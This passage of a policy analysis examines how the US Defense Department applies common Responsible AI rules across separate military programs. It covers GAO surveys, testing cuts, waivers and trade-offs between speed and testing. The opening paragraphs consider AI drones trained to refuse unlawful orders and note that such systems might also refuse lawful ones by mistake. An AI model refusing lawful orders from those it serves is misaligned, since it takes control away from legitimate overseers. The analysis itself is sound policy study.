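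The hardest problem for the proposal is identifying who or what would resist a coup. De Bruin's counterweights worked because their members had jobs and privileges to defend. An Air Force drone has no such interest in opposing an Army drone, and if both follow the same orders, dividing them between two services offers no protection. Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson and colleagues want, but those systems may also refuse lawful ones by mistake. The dispute over Claude also showed how strongly the Department objects to anything resembling a supplier's veto.

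One way around this is to keep enough people in charge of each part of the force that a coup would need many of them to agree. That gives up some of the speed and savings that make autonomous weapons attractive, and it keeps the old danger that parts of a divided force will fight each other. But it avoids leaving the hardest cases to software. After a disputed election, two people might each claim to be the lawful president and order the drones to protect the capital. A rule that the drones must obey the law would not settle which claimant they should obey, and whoever had written a more detailed rule might end up choosing the president.

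## Whether common safety rules hold across many AI programs

Elected leaders could order every military drone to obey one rule, such as never marking a vehicle near a hospital, and still not know whether each program follows it. The Department of Defense has had common rules for AI since 2020. In 2026, congressional auditors published two studies that help show how well those rules work across separately managed programs.

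### Rules from the center, execution by the components

The Department calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI." In February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In May 2021 the deputy secretary added six tenets, whose requirements include oversight, testing, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. A 2022 plan called the Pathway turned the tenets into 64 tasks.

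The CDAO writes the guidance, and the components carry it out with their own staff and money. According to GAO, a 2023 strategy also lets each component proceed based on how advanced it judges itself to be. The Army and the Air Force could therefore agree that target-recognition software should be reliable, but test it by different methods and with very different numbers of people.

The tenets are also weaker than formal Department policy. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). She added that people who build AI for the Department understood that the tenets were important.

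Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, sets further requirements for weapons. The Department revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and a weapon must have performed well under realistic conditions. According to DoD ManTech, the Department's manufacturing technology program, some autonomous weapons also need review by senior officials before formal development and before fielding.

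This review takes part of the decision away from the component, but whether a weapon needs the review depends on how the component classifies it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons that can already operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The brigade's target-recognition software would probably not need the extra review if a person approved each strike, even if that person approved everything the software marked.

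The directive also requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the Pathway, according to a Department of War summary. But in April 2026, CDAO records listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 tasks as unfinished. A weapon can still comply, but it is less clear what compliance means while those tasks are incomplete.

### Ten answers from ten components

GAO surveyed ten of the Department's components between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI use case. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists them as the five military services, two commands (Cyber and Special Operations) and three agencies (Defense Intelligence, Defense Threat Reduction and National Geospatial-Intelligence). EconoTimes reports most of the results.

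| Subject of the question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four reported none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

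Some of these answers are hard to interpret. A program that has identified risks may be safer than one that has not, because someone has looked for them. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty about monitoring. But monitoring is difficult to add late, since someone has to pay for the people, the data storage and the labels that show whether the software was right.

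The survey cannot show how common these weaknesses are. GAO warned that its results do not generalize, and ten use cases are fewer than 3 percent of the 378 the Department had counted. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The components also supplied the answers themselves, and nobody measured whether systems that follow the tenets make fewer mistakes.

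The survey covered only one use case from each component, so it also cannot show whether two programs that do the same job apply the rules in the same way. Its ten cases are still enough to refute the claim that common rules reliably reach every program, because the requirements in four of them did not reflect the tenets.

The center supports the components partly through a Responsible AI Working Council, which has existed since 2021 to help them compare methods and solve problems together. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which CDAO officials attributed to other work, including a generative AI toolkit. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during that period. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting information about other components' practices while it was building its own oversight system. The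 council now meets again, but GAO thought it might lapse again because it has no charter defining roles or how often it should meet.

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which would normally help components with such problems, has been understaffed. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions, including an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 the division had filled only three, or one for every 126 of the 378 use cases. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the office's restructuring.

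The Department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. NPR reported that the Department had carried out neither by October 22, though that was only eight days after GAO published the report. NPR asked when the Department would make the changes and got no answer. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Department to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing, which were still open in May 2026.

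### What the programs learn from one another

Landau thought an agency should try several approaches so that it could compare the results. That requires someone to record them and pass them on. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) found that the Department did not require this for AI purchases.

The study examined 13 AI purchases at the Department and three civilian agencies, along with 44 related contracts and agreements. Four of the purchases were military: an Air Force chatbot, an Army targeting aid for the XM-30 combat vehicle, an Army project to build AI infrastructure and test services, and Maven. Officials at all the agencies said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI.

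Maven's managers learned lessons that other programs could use. The Department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible, so officials could not hold suppliers accountable for what they delivered each week. Officials later added performance requirements and clearer terms on who owns the data, and gave several suppliers small contracts to test their products before buying more. An Army office about to buy target recognition could avoid Maven's early mistake if it learned of Maven's experience.

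Prices are another example. One proposal for the XM-30's targeting software would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army rejected it and looked for cheaper licenses. Another service that received a similar proposal could negotiate better if it knew the price the Army was offered and how the Army responded.

Sharing findings can help a lot even when each program is fairly bad at finding problems. Suppose four services use the same commercial model, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of discovering that the model mislabels ambulances. If they share their findings, each service's chance of knowing about the fault rises from 30 to 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴), because all four learn of it unless every one of them misses it. Without sharing, the Department pays for four sets of tests, but each service benefits only from its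 own.

The April study provides only limited evidence that military programs fail to learn from one another. It looked for a formal process but did not measure how often engineers and buyers exchange advice informally, and most of the lessons it describes concern contracts rather than faults in models. Rivalry between the services cannot fully explain any such failure, because none of the three civilian agencies required officials to record such lessons either. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired an AI tool for suicide prevention without documenting what it had learned, although it had other AI projects with the same purpose.

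The Department agreed to change its policy. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, a Department of War memorandum, also authorizes the CDAO to order the release of any Department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. A component that refuses must justify its refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days. The stated purpose is to let developers and operators exploit the data, but the power could also help with checking. For example, an Air Force tester might use it to obtain the Army's drone images and run them through both services' software.

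### Fewer outside checks and more waivers

While GAO was studying how components apply the rules, the Department was reducing some of the checks on them. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to have someone outside the services judge whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size, saying some of its functions were redundant. The Department later asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, a request the Senate discussed alongside the proposed drone command.

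The services still have their own test organizations, and the central office mainly oversees them, so Hegseth was right that some work overlaps. But the office exists to provide that overlap, because a service that built a weapon and wants to keep it has less reason to publicize a bad result. Whether the cut eliminated waste or weakened oversight depends on which tests the smaller office stops reviewing.

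The January strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers," along with contracting, hiring and permission to run software on military networks. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the Department would treat barriers in these areas as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences."

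Some waivers would be harmless or useful. If the Navy and the Air Force use the same software on nearly identical office networks, there is little point in making the second service repeat three months of paperwork. The strategy separately calls for components to accept each other's network approvals faster. But the board can also waive a test for harm to civilians if Department policy is the only rule that requires it.

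Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is responsible for the board. He also supervises the CDAO and receives the main AI projects' monthly progress reports, so it is clear who is accountable if the board waives the wrong test. But the same official decides whether to relax a rule and is under pressure to deliver the projects it delays, and most engineers would want those two jobs kept separate.

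The strategy's demand for new models adds to this pressure. Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to the military within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Network approval alone usually takes longer than that. A supplier may also release several versions a year, and each can behave differently on the same images or instructions.

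The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, calls for faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers," but also for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of controllability includes the ability to monitor a system's results and correct them, which three of GAO's ten components were unsure about.

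Several of its deadlines concern common rules:

- Within 90 days, by September 3, the Department was to update Directive 3000.09, and then review it every year.
- In the same period, other officials were to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, with requirements for carrying it out and reporting on it.
- Within 120 days, by October 3, the Department and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI to two White House officials for review.

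CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the weapons directive has never had a fixed revision cycle, so yearly review would be new. It seems sensible, given how much AI can change in a decade. Standard test methods might also help the services trust one another's results, which they rarely do now.

Commentators disagree about the memorandum as a whole. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) considers it part of a turn toward caution, while *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy organization EPIC, argues that it pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Both readings have some support. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing, but it also rescinded President Biden's memorandum on the subject and the associated guidance, which had listed prohibited uses of AI and required extra safeguards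 for high-impact ones. The effect depends largely on what replaces that guidance.

Congress has added some requirements by statute, which the board cannot waive. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Department to notify the defense committees when it changes Directive 3000.09, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 comes closer to a common rule by requiring a team led by the CDAO to develop a standard framework for assessing the Department's AI models, including their performance and security, by June 2027. But the CDAO is understaffed, and the Department could field new models for more than a year before the framework is ready.

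### The case for speed

Supporters of the new approach do not generally argue that safety is unimportant. Hegseth mainly argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." An American soldier whose software is two years out of date may die because an enemy's is newer. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

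They also argue that speed can make AI better. The strategy calls for giving operators the systems, collecting feedback within days and correcting faults quickly. Hegseth wrote that the leading models become smarter and more robust every day, so a slow approval process may leave a unit with an older, less reliable model. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that AI can enable precise operations with less harm to civilians. If so, delay leads to the loss of civilian as well as military lives.

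Officials outside the Pentagon's leadership share part of the complaint. In GAO's April study, Veterans Affairs leaders estimated that some ordinary federal contracts take two years to award. Managers of an Army AI project said in the same study that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not suit AI.

A simple calculation shows when this argument works. A hypothetical brigade scans 1,000 civilian vehicles a week with software that wrongly marks 2 percent of them, or 20 a week. The supplier offers an update that has a 90 percent chance of cutting wrongful marks to 10 a week and a 10 percent chance of having a hidden fault that raises them to 150. The table compares four ways of handling the update over six months.

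| Approach | Expected wrongful marks in 26 weeks |
|---|---|
| Keep the old software for the whole period | 520 |
| Install the update now, with no monitoring | 624 |
| Install it now, and return to the old software after four weeks if it is faulty | 338 |
| Test it for four weeks, then install it only if it is sound | 322 |

The supporters are right that a six-month delay can do more harm than installing an update immediately, but only if someone is monitoring the results and can go back to the old software. Without monitoring, the fast approach is the worst of the four. A four-week test does slightly better than immediate use here, assuming it always catches the fault, and it would fit within Hegseth's 30 days if the testers were ready to start when the model came out.

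The invented numbers may overstate the benefit of updating quickly, since real updates may reduce errors by less than half. They also leave out the enemy vehicles that better software would have found, which understates that benefit. A commander defending a base under attack might reasonably accept the update without the test. For most other units, a fast test and good monitoring are probably more useful than a choice between speed and safety. The Department has put much more visible effort into fast delivery than into the staff needed for testing and monitoring.

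### How much is due to the number of programs

Neither GAO study compared a group of parallel programs with a single program doing the same work, so there is no direct measurement of how much dividing work among programs contributes to the weaknesses. It is still possible to consider whether merging the programs would remove each one.

| Weakness | Would a single program have it too? |
|---|---|
| Components had trouble getting one another's methods | Mostly not, since there would be fewer organizations to coordinate |
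| The central Responsible AI office had filled three of ten posts | Yes |
| The Marine Corps reported no Responsible AI tools on classified networks | Yes, if it used the same networks |
| The Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency | Yes |
| Nobody had to record lessons from AI purchases | Yes, though fewer lessons would have to pass between organizations |
| Maven began without clear requirements | Yes, and Maven was one program |

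Maven is the clearest case of haste causing trouble without rivalry. The Department bought before it knew exactly what to ask for and lost some control over its suppliers. Maven's managers later corrected much of this, partly by assembling teams of engineers, testers and security experts. Merging all of the Department's AI programs would not by itself supply such people.

The current push for speed cannot explain some earlier problems. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office. The components answered GAO's survey by mid-August 2025, about five months before the January strategy, so the strategy cannot explain the four programs without matching requirements or the three that were unsure about monitoring. It may have made such problems more common since, but GAO's survey was too early to show this.

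Staffing is probably the more important cause, and it is a long-standing one. In an earlier review, GAO recommended that the Department set a timeline for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further information. If the Department cannot identify which of its people work on AI, it will have trouble moving them to where checking is weakest.

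By contrast, the Department has produced and revised guidance centrally. In March 2024 the CDAO issued guidance for annual reviews of its AI strategy, which GAO accepted as meeting an earlier recommendation. Issuing such guidance is much easier than finding out whether ten components follow the strategy.

The number of programs matters because it multiplies the testing required. If ten programs each receive a new model every month, and each needs five working days to test it, the Department needs 600 days of testing a year, or nearly three full-time testers. If the models changed twice a year, 100 days would be enough. A single program with monthly updates would need 60 days, but only if one test covered everything the ten programs do. If the program still had ten different uses, from ship maintenance to target recognition, a careful tester would still need close to ten tests.

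Programs can reduce this work by sharing tests, without merging. If all ten used the same commercial model, a central team could spend two days a month on common tests, and each program could spend three days on its own. The annual total would fall from 600 days to 384. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, already does something similar. Its staff test the performance of leading models from several companies and track the results over time, partly to decide whether new versions justify their higher prices. Military tests would have to be more demanding, and some would need classified data.

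Dividing the work among many programs also makes it harder for civilians to direct. GAO warned in February 2026 that Michael had little guarantee that research the services fund themselves matches the Department's priorities, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026). If central officials cannot be sure that the services study what the Department considers most important, they will probably also struggle to confirm that the services test for it.

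But the Department already has ways to press many separate organizations toward one goal. Hegseth's strategy promotes speed through accountable leaders, deadlines, monthly reports and funding tied to results, which are stronger methods than a 2021 memo and a council without a charter. The push for speed has reached at least one service. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink told leaders to "dismantle barriers" and deliver AI to operators.

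The Department could use the same methods for safety while leaving the programs separate. Each component could report monthly what share of its AI systems someone monitors, how many updates it fielded without testing, and which requirements the board waived for it. The deputy secretary would then know which programs needed attention, and Congress could ask for the same figures. Components might choose easy tests to improve their numbers, so an outside tester would have to check some of the results.

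The president's memorandum also orders the Department and other national security agencies to start sharing data and AI models for common missions. Shared test data would make it easier for separate programs to check one another. Sharing models could save money and testers' time, but if every service adopted the same target-recognition model, a second program would provide little check on the first.
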